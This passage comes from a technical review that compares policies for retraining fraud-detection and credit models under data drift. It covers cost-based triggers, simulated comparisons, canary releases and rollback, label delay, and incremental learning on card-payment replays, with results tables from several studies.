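Some of the comparisons may also be uneven. On the electricity data with α = 0.9, neither CARA nor the perfect schedule ever retrained, so both kept the initial model and should have had the same cost. The reported costs are 2.78 and 2.68, which suggests that they were tested on different stretches of data. This gap of 0.1 matters because UPF's lead on this dataset is 0.14. At the lower retraining cost of α = 0.1, UPF was clearly better than CARA but still retrained too rarely. It retrained 2.5 times on average and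 reached 75% accuracy, while the perfect schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%.

A company doesn't need to know α precisely. On the Epicgames data, α had to be far off before UPF's cost rose by more than 1%, and overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. Timing was a bigger problem. When α was low, UPF retrained about as often as it should have but at the wrong moments, and methods that retrained more often did better. This is worrying for fraud detection, because past error rates rarely show when a new gang will arrive. In the experiments, UPF also had each period's labels by the next period, whereas a payment company's most recent error rates would be incomplete.

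### Returns, thresholds and budgets

*Towards cost-sensitive adaptation* (Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl, 2015) treats an update as an investment. To calculate the return on that investment, the company keeps the old model running alongside the new one until the next update, adds up the reduction in errors and divides it by the cost of updating.

In a test on hourly data from a chemical reactor, updating every hour gave the lowest error, but updating every 54 hours gave the highest return on the cost of updating. A company that maximised this return could still update too rarely. If one schedule costs €100 and saves €1,000, while another costs €1,000 and saves €5,000, the first saves twice as much per euro spent, but the second leaves the company €3,100 better off. It makes more sense to convert the benefit and the cost to money and subtract the cost from the benefit.

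The framework includes four kinds of cost, for computing, delayed predictions, labels and communication, but the experiments counted only computing. That seems a poor fit for finance, where investigators' labels also cost money. Žliobaitė and colleagues cite the credit bureau TransUnion, whose chief information officer said that the main costs of data were for moving and storing it.

CARA estimates how much the model's recent mistakes matter for the cases it now has to score. For each new case, it averages the model's errors on the latest labelled data, giving more weight to similar cases. If a lender has stopped making car loans, for example, errors on old car loans count for little. CARA then subtracts the same average for the model's training data. The company retrains when the total exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold that would have cost least on historical data.

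On three real datasets, this version of CARA cost 6–26% more than a perfect schedule, while retraining after ADWIN alarms cost 74–286% more. However, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis calculated these costs with CARA's own measure of staleness, and ADWIN takes no account of the cost of retraining. ADWIN was more accurate on all three datasets. On the forest data, it reached 80% accuracy with 43 retrainings, while CARA reached 66% with 17. Tuning CARA's threshold added little. An untuned rule, which retrained whenever the estimated staleness exceeded the cost of retraining, came within 9–26% of the perfect schedule's cost.

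CARA needs labels for the latest data when it makes each decision. A payment company would have to compare today's payments with mistakes that are at least a month old. Because of selective labels, it would also know least about the riskiest payments. CARA also treats any rise in errors as a sign that the model is stale, and Regol and colleagues object that this assumes the task never gets harder. In a year when defaults are harder to predict, a lender using CARA might retrain repeatedly for little benefit.

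*RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) limits the average cost of updates rather than assigning a cost to errors. Each update adds its cost to a running debt, and each period's allowance reduces that debt. Suppose an update costs 1 and the allowance is 0.1 per period. Starting from no debt, the method updates if the estimated benefit, multiplied by a chosen weight, exceeds 0.4. The update raises this threshold to 1.3, which then falls by 0.1 per period without an update until it is back at 0.4. A large enough rise in errors can therefore trigger two updates in quick succession, but the method must then make fewer later.

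With this allowance, the method reached 73% accuracy on images that changed suddenly, compared with 55% for a fixed schedule. When new kinds of image arrived slowly, the figures were 67% and 61%. On a second dataset, of digit images, the gap under slow drift was only 1.5 points. Good timing seems to matter most when drift is sudden. This supports triggered retraining against new fraud methods, if the evidence arrives in time.

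The method often would not work well for fraud detection. It estimates the benefit of an update from how far the current loss on labelled data is above its past minimum and how much that loss has just risen. If labels took a month to arrive, it would react a month late. If fraud became permanently harder to detect, the loss would stay above its old minimum, and the company could use up its budget on updates that don't help. The method also trains only on the latest data and is meant for drift without cycles. A payment model updated this way might lose performance on older patterns (catastrophic forgetting) and do badly when holiday shopping returns.

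### Costs that are hard to price

In Katz's example, each update takes four hours of an engineer's time, which costs $600. A bank may also need independent validators to review the new model, and it cannot easily hire more of them for a busy month. If the validators can approve only 12 models a year, the invented payment company has to wait about 30 days between updates. This raises its cost from €4,000 to about €6,700 a day, before counting label delay. A budget like the one in *RCCDA* describes this situation better than a price per update.

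Errors also have different costs. The experiments with UPF and CARA counted them equally, but the formula of Regol and colleagues can accommodate unequal costs if a company can estimate them. Suppose the current model misses 80 frauds a day and blocks 380 genuine payments, while a candidate misses 60 and blocks 500. The candidate makes 100 more errors, so a rule based on accuracy would reject it. But if a missed fraud costs €100 and a blocked payment €5, the candidate saves €1,400 a day and repays a €20,000 update in about two weeks. If a blocked payment costs €20, the candidate loses €400 a day. It stops saving money when a blocked payment costs about €17, and few companies can estimate that cost so precisely, because it depends on how many blocked customers shop elsewhere afterwards.

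The new model may also be worse than the old one. Katz suggests adding a premium to the cost of each update, based on how often past releases went wrong. Suppose 1% of the automatic updates in the first example are faulty, and a faulty model costs €50,000 a day and goes unnoticed for ten days. The expected damage is €5,000 per update, which raises the cost of an update from €200 to €5,200. Updating every day would then cost €5,400 a day, excluding label delay. Manual retraining every ten days would cost €4,000 a day, assuming that manual tests catch every fault and take no time. Automatic updates every five days would still save money, at about €2,040 a day. If the company could detect a faulty model and roll it back within a day, the expected damage would fall to €500 per update, and updating every two days would cost about €750 a day.

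## Simulated comparisons of retraining policies

A company that applies these cost rules has to estimate how quickly its model is getting worse and how much a new one would help. Researchers can avoid those estimates by simulating drift. They decide when the data changes, run several retraining policies on the same stream of cases and count the errors.

### Four policies with a limited budget

In *When to Retrain*, Sawan Dasari compared four policies in 3,933 runs. The first retrains at equal intervals, the second when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeds a threshold, and the third when ADWIN detects a change in the error rate. The fourth never retrains. The first three could each retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per run. Training and deploying a new model took between 3 and 2,050 cases, during which the old model stayed in service and no other retraining could start.

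The synthetic streams had 10,000 cases, and the relation between features and outcome changed after the first 5,000. It changed all at once, gradually over 1,000 cases, or back and forth every 1,000 cases. Dasari also built streams of 50,000 cases from network traffic, where the task is to detect intrusions, and from LendingClub loans. Every run used a linear classifier. In 1,596 runs the classifier stayed frozen between retrains, and in the others it was also updated incrementally after every case. The table shows the average accuracy after the drift began.

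| Data | Between retrains | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Incremental updates | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Network traffic | Incremental updates | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| LendingClub | Incremental updates | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Synthetic | Frozen | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network traffic | Frozen | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
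| LendingClub | Frozen | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

The retraining policy hardly mattered when models were updated incrementally. Dasari made 54 pairwise comparisons of the policies and counted a difference as practical if it was larger than two percentage points and also large relative to its variation between runs. None of the 54 differences met both criteria with incremental updates, while 44 did with a frozen model. On LendingClub, periodic retraining did slightly worse than no retraining, because each new model was trained on a small set of recent loans and lost what the old one had learned.

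Dasari concludes that companies should invest in incremental updates before better triggers. The loan results support this much less than the other results do. Incremental updates alone beat the best policy for a frozen model by about 12 percentage points on the synthetic data and the network traffic, but by only 1.1 points on the LendingClub loans. A lender that retrained a frozen model on a schedule would therefore have lost very little.

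### Why the triggers lost to a schedule

The results for the frozen model on synthetic data depend on the type of drift:

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Both triggers did worse than the schedule under abrupt and gradual drift. They did better when the drift kept reversing, because they could respond soon after each switch, but that advantage was not statistically significant.

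The error-threshold policy mostly ran out of retrains too early. With short delays and abrupt drift, it retrained 11.7 times on average before the drift and never afterwards. The three budgets also average 11.7, so it had used every retrain by the time the data changed. Its accuracy was 49.3%, almost the same as with no retraining.

False alarms are unsurprising with these settings. The normal error rate was 23.8%, with a standard error of 3.0 points in a window of 200 cases, so about one window in seven would exceed the 27% threshold by chance. Dasari had tuned the threshold to avoid false alarms on one random stream, but it still produced them on another.

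Slowing deployment so that each retraining took 520 cases unexpectedly raised accuracy to 71.7%, slightly above the average for periodic retraining. The policy could not start another retraining in the meantime, so it retrained 3.7 times before the abrupt drift and 4.2 times after it. A compulsory wait between retrains might therefore have fixed most of the problem without slowing deployment. Dasari did not test such a rule, or a schedule with extra retrains after alarms, so the experiment shows only that these particular triggers worked badly.

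ADWIN had the opposite problem. Dasari lists a window of 500 cases and a δ of 0.002. With those settings, ADWIN's basic cut condition requires the error rates in the two halves of the window to differ by about 24 percentage points. Abrupt drift raised the frozen model's error rate by about 27 points, from 24% to 51%, and ADWIN missed the change in some runs. When the drift was gradual, with the same rise spread over 1,000 cases, the two halves differed by only about seven points, and ADWIN used just 30% of its retraining budget.

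The delay between starting a retraining and deploying the model also wasted part of the budget. The periodic policy was allowed 20 retrains in 10,000 cases, or one every 500, but each took 520. The retraining that began at case 500 was still running at case 1,000, so the policy skipped that date and waited until case 1,500. It completed about 10 retrains instead of 20. Similarly, a bank that plans a new model every month but needs five weeks to test and approve it would release one only every two months. If the simulated policy had started each retraining as soon as the previous one finished, instead of waiting for the next scheduled date, it could have completed about 19.

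### When a model's own updates hide the drift

With incremental updates, ADWIN triggered retraining only about once per run under abrupt or gradual drift. Accuracy did not suffer, because the model had already adapted. But a detector that triggers so rarely may not suit a company that also wants to alert investigators when fraudsters change their methods.

In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied drift detection in a forest of decision trees that learns from every case and replaces trees when their errors rise. They monitored the forest's errors with the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up errors in excess of the normal rate and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. If the forest recovers quickly, the total never reaches that limit. On simulated financial returns, the test detected none of 1,080 drifts when it monitored the forest, but 932 when it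 monitored a single tree that did not adapt in this way. In a separate experiment, ordinary learning within the existing trees removed 98.6% of the extra errors after a drift, and replacing trees added very little.

This can explain only part of Dasari's result. ADWIN doesn't need a long run of errors, and it detected nearly all of the same simulated drifts when it checked after every case. The 24-point difference that the test required was probably a bigger obstacle in Dasari's runs. A company could avoid the problem by scoring the same cases with a frozen model and monitoring that model's errors. When Minato and colleagues used a forest that could not replace its trees, the Page–Hinkley test detected 913 of the 1,080 drifts.

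### Fraud data that drifted without doing much damage

Dasari also tried to include IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,000 payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Of its 428 features, 190 differed significantly between the first and second halves of the data. But the model did not consistently get worse, so Dasari left the dataset out of the main experiment.

If the tests used all the payments, even a gap of about half a percentage point between a feature's cumulative distributions would have been significant at the level Dasari used. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* found gaps of up to 22 points in the same dataset, and significant changes in 54–70% of the features. A random forest trained on the early payments still showed no significant loss of AUC in any of the four later periods.

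Other models did perform worse over time. The same work tested an isolation forest, which learns without labels and flags unusual payments, and the area under its precision–recall curve fell by 46% between the first and last test periods. A shift in the features changes what counts as unusual, so it may affect this kind of model more than one trained on known frauds. But the F1 scores described earlier suggest that retraining would have recovered little of the loss.

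ADWIN did badly on IEEE-CIS, using up the whole retraining budget in 51 of 54 configurations before the midpoint, which Dasari treated as the start of the drift. Dasari blames class imbalance for making the errors too volatile. That explanation seems doubtful, because a model that approves every payment is wrong only 3.5% of the time, and ADWIN's basic condition is met only when the error rate differs by 20 points or more within a window of 500. Either the settings were much more sensitive than those for the synthetic data, or the linear model's error rate swung widely. Some of the alarms may also have been correct, since real payments can change well before the midpoint of a dataset.

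The overall error rate can also be too steady to help detect drift. On three versions of a public bank account fraud dataset, Minato and colleagues found that the error rate barely changed between periods. No combination of monitor and model they tried detected the drift with an F1 above 0.11.

Leaving out IEEE-CIS made sense for comparing policies, because no policy can do much better than the others if the old model keeps working. It also means the main experiment covers only data on which drift makes the old model worse. A payment company whose data resembles IEEE-CIS might gain little from any of these policies.

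### Why incremental updates may work less well for payments and loans

Dasari also added artificial drift to the real data, which probably accounts for much of the loss in accuracy. On network traffic, the model that was never retrained was right only 28.7% of the time, so reversing all its predictions would have raised its accuracy to 71.3%. Changes in fraud or credit seldom make an old model wrong this often. On LendingClub, the model's accuracy was 48.9%, even though Shoeibi and colleagues found that three-year-old models ranked LendingClub borrowers nearly as well as new ones.

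About 20% of LendingClub loans default, so predicting that every borrower will repay is right about 80% of the time. None of the policies was more than 71.5% accurate on the loan data, so they all did worse than this simple rule, unless the sampling or the artificial drift changed the share of defaults.

An advantage found with a linear model can also disappear with another type of model. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, trained neural networks to forecast measurements such as human movement and the state of a chemical plant. They compared incremental updates with complete retraining after a sudden drift, once a test indicated that there was enough new data. Retraining gave a lower mean squared error in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For one network on the movement data, the error was 7.1 with retraining and 412.6 with incremental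 updates, which suggests that the updates had become unstable. The exception was a larger network on car sensor data. None of the datasets was financial.

Label delay is the most serious obstacle for payments and loans. In Dasari's simulation, the true outcome arrives immediately after each prediction. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* puts the usual delay at 30–180 days for fraud and 12–36 months for credit. Until labels arrive, the model cannot learn a new pattern, however often it is updated.

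Late labels can be especially harmful when drift recurs. In Dasari's synthetic stream, the data alternates between two patterns every 1,000 cases. If labels arrived 1,000 cases late, the model would always be learning one pattern while predicting the other, and updating after every case would make it fit the wrong one more closely. Holiday shopping could cause a milder version of this problem, because December's chargebacks arrive after customers have returned to their usual habits.

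Labels can also arrive in a misleading order. Suppose a payment company launches a new product and labels payments as genuine if they are still undisputed after a month. Two weeks after the launch, the only labels for the product are frauds. A model trained on each label as it arrived would learn to classify every purchase of the product as fraud. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate made from the available labels is only out of date if the delay is unrelated to the outcome and the model's decision, but it is also biased if the delay depends on either.

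Delayed labels also reduced model performance in experiments outside finance. The same work cites Parreira and Prati, who tested seven lengths of delay on eleven datasets and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found large losses of accuracy when models learned only from late labels. Established methods that also used the newest unlabelled cases did no better than training on the late labels alone. Training more on older labelled cases that resembled the newest ones recovered the lost accuracy. This could work for a payment company when its mix of customers changes, but a new fraud method may have no similar labelled cases.

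### Retrain, alert or roll back

A policy can do more than choose between retraining and waiting. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a framework called RAR that can also alert staff or return to the previous model. It works as follows:

1. Retrain only if a drift test has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels for the planned training data have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. These are the framework's three gates.
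2. If the test has raised an alarm but either of the other gates fails, alert staff and keep the current model.
3. After retraining, let the new model decide 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels. This is the first stage of a canary release.
4. In the second stage, let it decide all cases until another 600 have labels, while the old model scores them in the background.
5. Keep the new model only if the second stage provides enough evidence that it is better.

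The last step uses only the cases that exactly one of the models got right. If the new model was right on 60 of these and the old one on 40, the statistic is (60 − 40) / √100 = 2, which is above the required 1. If the split is 52 to 48, the statistic is 0.4 and the old model stays in use.

During either stage, the framework rolls back if the new model is clearly less accurate than the old one, does worse than always predicting the most common class, or receives corrupted features. After a rollback for poor performance, retraining pauses for a fixed period, but a severe fall in accuracy can end the pause early. After a rollback for corrupted features, retraining pauses until the features look normal again or a longer time limit expires.

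All these checks take time, and the framework also waits for delayed labels three times, once before training and once in each of the two stages of the canary release. Labels in the main experiment arrived 800 cases late, so these waits account for 2,400 of the about 6,390 cases that a full update takes. A payment company that relied on chargebacks with a 30-day delay would spend 90 days waiting for labels in every update. Quick answers from investigators would shorten the wait if they checked enough of the canary's cases.

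### The checks often cost more than they saved

Sadeghian and colleagues ran the framework on 13 streams, eight real and five made by adding drift or faults to real data. The subjects included electricity prices, flight delays, forest types and insects, but not finance. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retrains, alerts and rollbacks, all measured in prediction errors. The table gives each policy's average rank across the 13 streams, where 1 is best.

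| Policy | Retrain costs 1 error | Retrain costs 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain every 2,700 cases | 1.77 | 4.00 |
| Retrain after each ADWIN alarm | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Retrain after alarms, with a canary release | 3.38 | 2.69 |
| Full framework (RAR) | 3.65 | 2.96 |
| Never retrain | 4.46 | 3.54 |
| Alerts only | 5.58 | 4.65 |

The researchers had predicted that their framework would beat the simpler policies on most streams. At the low retraining penalty, it beat alarm-triggered retraining on only three of the 13 streams, and it never beat all four of the serious alternatives on the same stream. At the high penalty, the policies' ranks no longer differed significantly. On each of four streams, the framework beat regular retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining over some range of penalties. The range with the lowest minimum was 41 to 1,013 errors per retrain, and the range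 with the highest minimum was 237 to 961.

For the invented payment company in the previous section, an error costs €50. A manual retraining at €20,000 therefore costs as much as 400 errors, which lies within all four ranges, while an automatic update at €200 costs as much as only four. But the company scores 100,000 payments a day, and most of the streams contain fewer than 600,000 cases in total. Each retrain would affect far more decisions at the company than in the streams, so even €20,000 could be small relative to the benefit. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that elaborate checks suit expensive manual retraining but not cheap automatic updates.

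Removing the canary release from the framework, and with it any possibility of a rollback, raised the score at the low price on 11 of the 13 streams. The gain was equivalent to between about 1% and 10% of all predictions. The canary release had rejected many new models that would have been useful, and the framework could not start another retraining while it waited for labels. On the forest data, the framework retrained about 60 times per run with the canary release and 99 times without it.

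This is not a reason for a bank to skip testing, because the experiment counts every error equally and so leaves out the harm from a faulty model that blocks thousands of customers or lets through a few very large frauds. The experiment does show that a test on a few hundred recent cases poorly predicts a model's performance over the next several thousand. With 600 labelled cases, the framework can reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least about two to three percentage points, and it often misses smaller improvements.

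A simpler rule retrained after an alarm only if the estimated loss of accuracy, multiplied by the expected time until the next alarm, exceeded the penalty for retraining, which was measured in errors. With a penalty of one or ten errors, this rule beat the full framework on ten of the 13 streams. With a penalty of 1,000 errors, the results were mixed, partly because the rule sometimes stopped retraining almost completely.

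### Corrupted data and late labels

Rollback should be most useful when a faulty data feed looks like drift and the software trains a new model on the faulty data. To test this, Sadeghian and colleagues corrupted flight data subtly enough that the framework's automatic checks missed more than 99% of the corruption. The canary release caught at least one bad model in 22 of 30 runs. Even so, the framework scored about 301,500, compared with 327,300 for retraining after every alarm and 291,700 for never retraining.

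One reason is that the framework trained on fewer labelled cases than the simpler policies. Another may be that the corruption continued until the end of the stream, so a model trained on corrupted features can be the right one for the cases that follow. The danger is greater when staff repair the feed after a day, because the company is left with a model that has learned the fault. On a stream with a temporary fault followed by real drift, the framework made 207 more correct predictions than alarm-triggered retraining, but it made fewer when the test used a different type of model.

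The different pauses after a rollback made no measurable difference on the stream that the researchers had designed to test them. The researchers then built another stream, in which a fault ended shortly before a real drift. A fixed pause of 5,000 cases kept the old model in service through the drift, while the framework resumed retraining as soon as the data was clean. Accuracy was 62.5% with the fixed pause and 67.0% with the framework. The researchers placed the drift where it would produce this effect, so the result shows that the mechanism can help but not how often it would.

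Late labels did not always lower the framework's score. On a group of four streams, reducing the delay from 800 cases to 200 raised the score by about 2,400 on average, but on two streams of insect data, removing the delay entirely lowered it by about 21,200. Late labels can't contain more information than prompt ones, so the delay probably changed when the framework retrained and which new models passed the canary release. Because the score depended so strongly on timing, a company would have to test the framework's settings with its own delays.

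Label delay had a more predictable effect in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which tested another system that chooses between several responses, this time on medical images. As the delay grew from 0 to 100 steps, detection time stayed about the same, but recovery time rose from 54 to 78 steps because the system needed the labels to confirm that it was safe to leave its cautious fallback mode.

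### Retraining when the inputs change

Monitoring inputs makes it possible to decide when to retrain without waiting for labels. Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between recent features and those from the last retraining. This entropy trigger retrained the model when the divergence rose more than two standard deviations above its own moving average. Shikhman also set up policies that retrained at every step, retrained when the model's losses rose, or never retrained, but tabulated average log loss only for the entropy trigger and retraining at every step. Log loss penalises confident wrong predictions, and lower values are better.

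| Data | Loss, retraining at every step | Loss, entropy trigger | Share of steps with a triggered retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drift | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15.0% |
| US share index fund | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeats | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

On the first three datasets, the trigger nearly matched or slightly beat constant retraining with far fewer new models. The financial result means very little. The task was to predict whether the fund would rise the next day, and always predicting a 50% probability would give a log loss of 0.693. Both policies did worse than that, so their models had learned nothing useful that they could lose through drift.

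The trigger may also have worked more like an irregular schedule than a response to drift. It fired at 1.5–2.7% of steps on the three real datasets, and random, normally distributed noise rises more than two standard deviations above its mean 2.3% of the time. A moving average is also a poor baseline for slow drift because it follows the drift. If the divergence rises steadily and without noise, the gap between it and its average becomes constant, and the estimated standard deviation settles at the size of that gap. The divergence then stays one standard deviation above its average and never triggers a retrain, however far the data has moved.

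On heartbeat data, the entropy trigger's loss was two and a half times that of constant retraining. Shikhman attributes this to changes in how the features relate to normal and abnormal beats, which tests on the inputs alone can miss.

### Where the three studies agree

In all three studies, frequent or regular retraining generally did best when retraining cost little. Periodic retraining did best for Dasari's frozen models except under recurring drift, and it had the best average rank in Sadeghian and colleagues' study when the retraining cost was low. Retraining at every step was far better for Shikhman's heartbeat model. Triggers mainly reduced the number of retrains. Whether that was worth a loss of accuracy depended on the cost of retraining and on whether the alarms were related to the model's errors.

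The studies differ on how much false alarms matter because they limit retraining differently. Dasari gave each policy a fixed number of retrains, so every unnecessary one left fewer for the real drift. Sadeghian and colleagues allowed unlimited retraining but applied a fixed penalty each time. On one of their streams with abrupt drift, retraining after every alarm produced 17 new models before the drift, compared with two for the full framework, but still scored higher when the penalty was low. Dasari's setup is closer to that of a bank whose validators can approve only a few models a year. Sadeghian's is closer to that of a payment company with automatic updates, provided that its software can distinguish useful new models from harmful ones before the chargebacks arrive.

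## Card payment replays: refitting against incremental learning

Replays of real payments can withhold each label for as long as a company would have waited for it, so they test frequent updating more fairly than simulations such as those in *When to Retrain*, which supply every label immediately. Most replays that compare ways of updating appeared between 2015 and 2024 and use payments from 2013 to 2022. Fraud methods have changed since then, so these results describe past conditions, and only a few newer studies help show whether they still hold.

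### Quick labels and late labels

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) replayed 21.8 million European card payments from September 2013 to January 2014 and another 7.6 million from 2014. Every day, investigators checked the 100 highest-scoring payments and labelled them at once. All other labels arrived after seven days. The system could therefore train on the 700 payments investigators had labelled in the past week and about 2.6 million payments from the 16 days before that.

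These two sets differ in fraud rate as well as age. About 0.2% of the older payments were frauds, compared with more than half of the alerts. Because the alerts contain only suspicious payments, a model trained on them learns to tell frauds from genuine payments that look like frauds, but its training data includes hardly any ordinary purchases. The older payments include many ordinary purchases but none of this week's frauds.

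The researchers trained one random forest on each set and averaged the two scores:

combined score = ½ · score from the alert model + ½ · score from the late-label model

If the two models score a payment 0.95 and 0.35, its combined score is 0.65, probably too low to be among the top 100 of the day's 160,000 payments. A payment that both models score 0.90 is much more likely to reach the top 100. The table shows alert precision, the share of the 100 daily alerts that were frauds.

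| Training labels | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| All labels in a single model | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Two models with averaged scores | 69.7% | 65.7% |

The 2013 data had about 304 frauds a day. With the same number of phone calls, the two models together caught about 70 of them and the single model caught 56.

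The single model hardly benefited from the investigators' labels, probably because of how the researchers balanced the classes. Each of its trees was trained on all the frauds, about 5,300, and a similar number of randomly chosen genuine payments. Investigators had cleared only about 300 of the 2.6 million genuine payments, so each tree's sample included, on average, fewer than one of the model's false alarms.

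In their larger study of more than 75 million payments, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues again found that separate models gave more precise alerts. Changing the weights in the average made little difference. Even the best weight for each day, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.52 and barely improved precision. An ideal model trained on prompt labels for every payment beat the model trained only on late labels, so even a one-week delay hurt performance.

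Tests gave mixed results on whether the separate alert model helps most after a sudden change. When the researchers joined months from different parts of the record to test this, the share of checked cards with a fraud fell by 7.7% for the two-model system and by 12.5% for the model trained only on late labels. In three similar tests in the 2015 study, the two-model system's lead over the single model grew after the change in one, shrank in another and stayed the same in the third.

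All these systems fitted new models every day, so the gain came from using prompt labels well and says nothing about incremental updating.

### Daily refits and daily adjustments

Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues (2021) compared refitting with incremental learning in *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection*. They used about 50 million online payments, 0.2% of them fraudulent, that the payments company Worldline handled over 153 days. They used the first 61 days for initial training and the last 70 for testing, and labels arrived seven days late. Every model used the neural network design that Worldline had in production. A refit trained a new network on the latest two months of labelled payments, while an incremental update gave the existing network one more round of training on only the new payments.

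The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.2%, the same as the fraud rate.

| Update | AUPRC | Precision of 100 daily alerts | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.7% | 20.4% | none |
| Refit every 30 days | 6.5% | 20.2% | 91 seconds |
| Refit every day | 10.0% | 22.8% | 95 seconds |
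| Incremental, every 30 days | 9.7% | 23.3% | 42 seconds |
| Incremental, every 7 days | 10.3% | 23.0% | 10 seconds |
| Incremental, every day | 10.2% | 23.2% | 0.5 seconds |

The daily refit and the daily incremental update did not differ significantly in AUPRC. The refit took about 190 times as long, but it took only 95 seconds a day, which is hardly a burden for a payments company. A better argument for incremental updates is that the company doesn't need to keep two months of customers' payments for training. Weekly updates did as well as daily ones, and updating weekly would give staff time to test each version before its release.

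The monthly comparison is poor evidence for incremental learning. The monthly refit did no better than a model that was never updated, while the monthly incremental update did almost as well as the daily one. The two monthly methods used equally recent payments, so the age of the data cannot explain the gap, and something else about the training must have differed.

The highest AUPRC, 11.6%, came from averaging ten incrementally updated networks trained to make different errors. The researchers did not try averaging ten refitted networks, which would probably have helped too.

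### Measuring what a model forgets

A network that trains only on each day's new labels may lose patterns that have not appeared for a while. In *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024) measured this loss on a Worldline dataset of the same size, length and fraud rate. They saved the model after each daily update and tested each saved version on other days' payments. The results form a matrix with one row for each day of payments and one column for each version of the model. Performance on days whose labels had not yet arrived measures plasticity, the ability to learn new patterns, and performance on older days measures stability, the ability to keep old ones.

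Their measure of forgetting, which they call regret, is

regret = (performance just after learning a day's labels − later performance) / performance just after learning them

Suppose that on 8 March a model trains on the labels for 1 March and then ranks 30 of the 1 March frauds in its top 100. If the 8 April version ranks only 24 of them there, the regret is 6 / 30, or 20%. This probably overstates the loss of useful knowledge, because the 8 March version had just trained on the same payments used in the test. Part of the later drop may come from forgetting individual payments rather than general patterns.

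The researchers compared 13 methods, including several remedies for forgetting. **Replay** mixes old records into the new training data, and here they used one old payment for every two new ones. Lebichot and colleagues consider replay incompatible with European data protection law, so they also tested synthetic payments generated by a second network. A simpler remedy is to freeze all layers of the network except the last, so that updates cannot alter most of what it learned in initial training. Moment matching averages the weights of successive versions of the network.

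**Elastic weight consolidation** penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. It minimises

error on new payments + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

where wᵢ is a weight, Fᵢ is its estimated importance for earlier data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the total if its importance is 100, but only 0.005 if its importance is 1. The network therefore adapts mainly through weights that its earlier predictions depended on least.

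| Method | Precision of 100 daily alerts | AUPRC | Order of forgetting (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 20.5% | 7.0% | – |
| Refitted every day | 22.6% | 10.1% | – |
| Incremental, no remedy | 23.0% | 10.3% | 5 |
| Moment matching | 23.2% | 9.9% | 1 |
| Replay of old payments | 23.4% | 9.5% | 2 |
| Replay of synthetic payments | 24.0% | 10.2% | 2 |
| Frozen layers | 25.0% | 10.9% | 3 |
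| Ten networks with different errors | 26.2% | 11.7% | 4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 24.2% | 10.6% | 6 |

The researchers ranked the methods by how much they forgot, so the results don't show how many frauds would be missed because of it. Moment matching and replay of old payments forgot the least but had a lower AUPRC on new payments than plain incremental updating. Elastic weight consolidation forgot the most, although it is designed to prevent forgetting. The researchers attribute this to tuning every method for precision on new payments, which led them to a λ of only 0.01. For Worldline's purposes, they preferred an average of ten partly frozen networks, which reached 25.4% precision and forgot relatively little.

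Forgetting may have done no harm in these five months. A model refitted on a two-month window loses everything older, yet it detected new frauds about as well as the plain incremental model. The danger is greater when an old pattern returns after a long absence, as Christmas shopping does, and the researchers left that case to future work. Until someone tests it over several years, checking each update on payments from the previous December would be a sensible precaution.

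### New payee accounts at a French bank

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) compared models that learn from each record as soon as its label arrives with models that wait for a large batch. The data, from the French banking group BPCE, covered 6.5 million payee accounts that customers added between September 2021 and August 2022. The task was to predict whether anyone would use a new account for a fraudulent transfer within 30 days. Fewer than 0.1% of the accounts were fraudulent, or roughly 500 a month.

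The bank identified most fraudulent accounts within a few days but waited 30 days before labelling the remaining accounts genuine. This seems to favour incremental learning, since a model could learn about September's frauds in September, while a monthly refit would have to wait until early November for a complete set of September's labels.

The researchers trained the initial models on three months of data and tested them from January to August 2022. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted decision trees, and TabSRA is a neural network whose predictions are easier to explain.

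| Model | Update | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | After each label | 14.2% |
| XGBoost | Never | 19.9% |
| XGBoost | Monthly refit on one month | 19.2% |
| XGBoost | Monthly refit on three months | 23.4% |
| TabSRA | Never | 14.8% |
| TabSRA | Monthly refit on one month | 15.7% |
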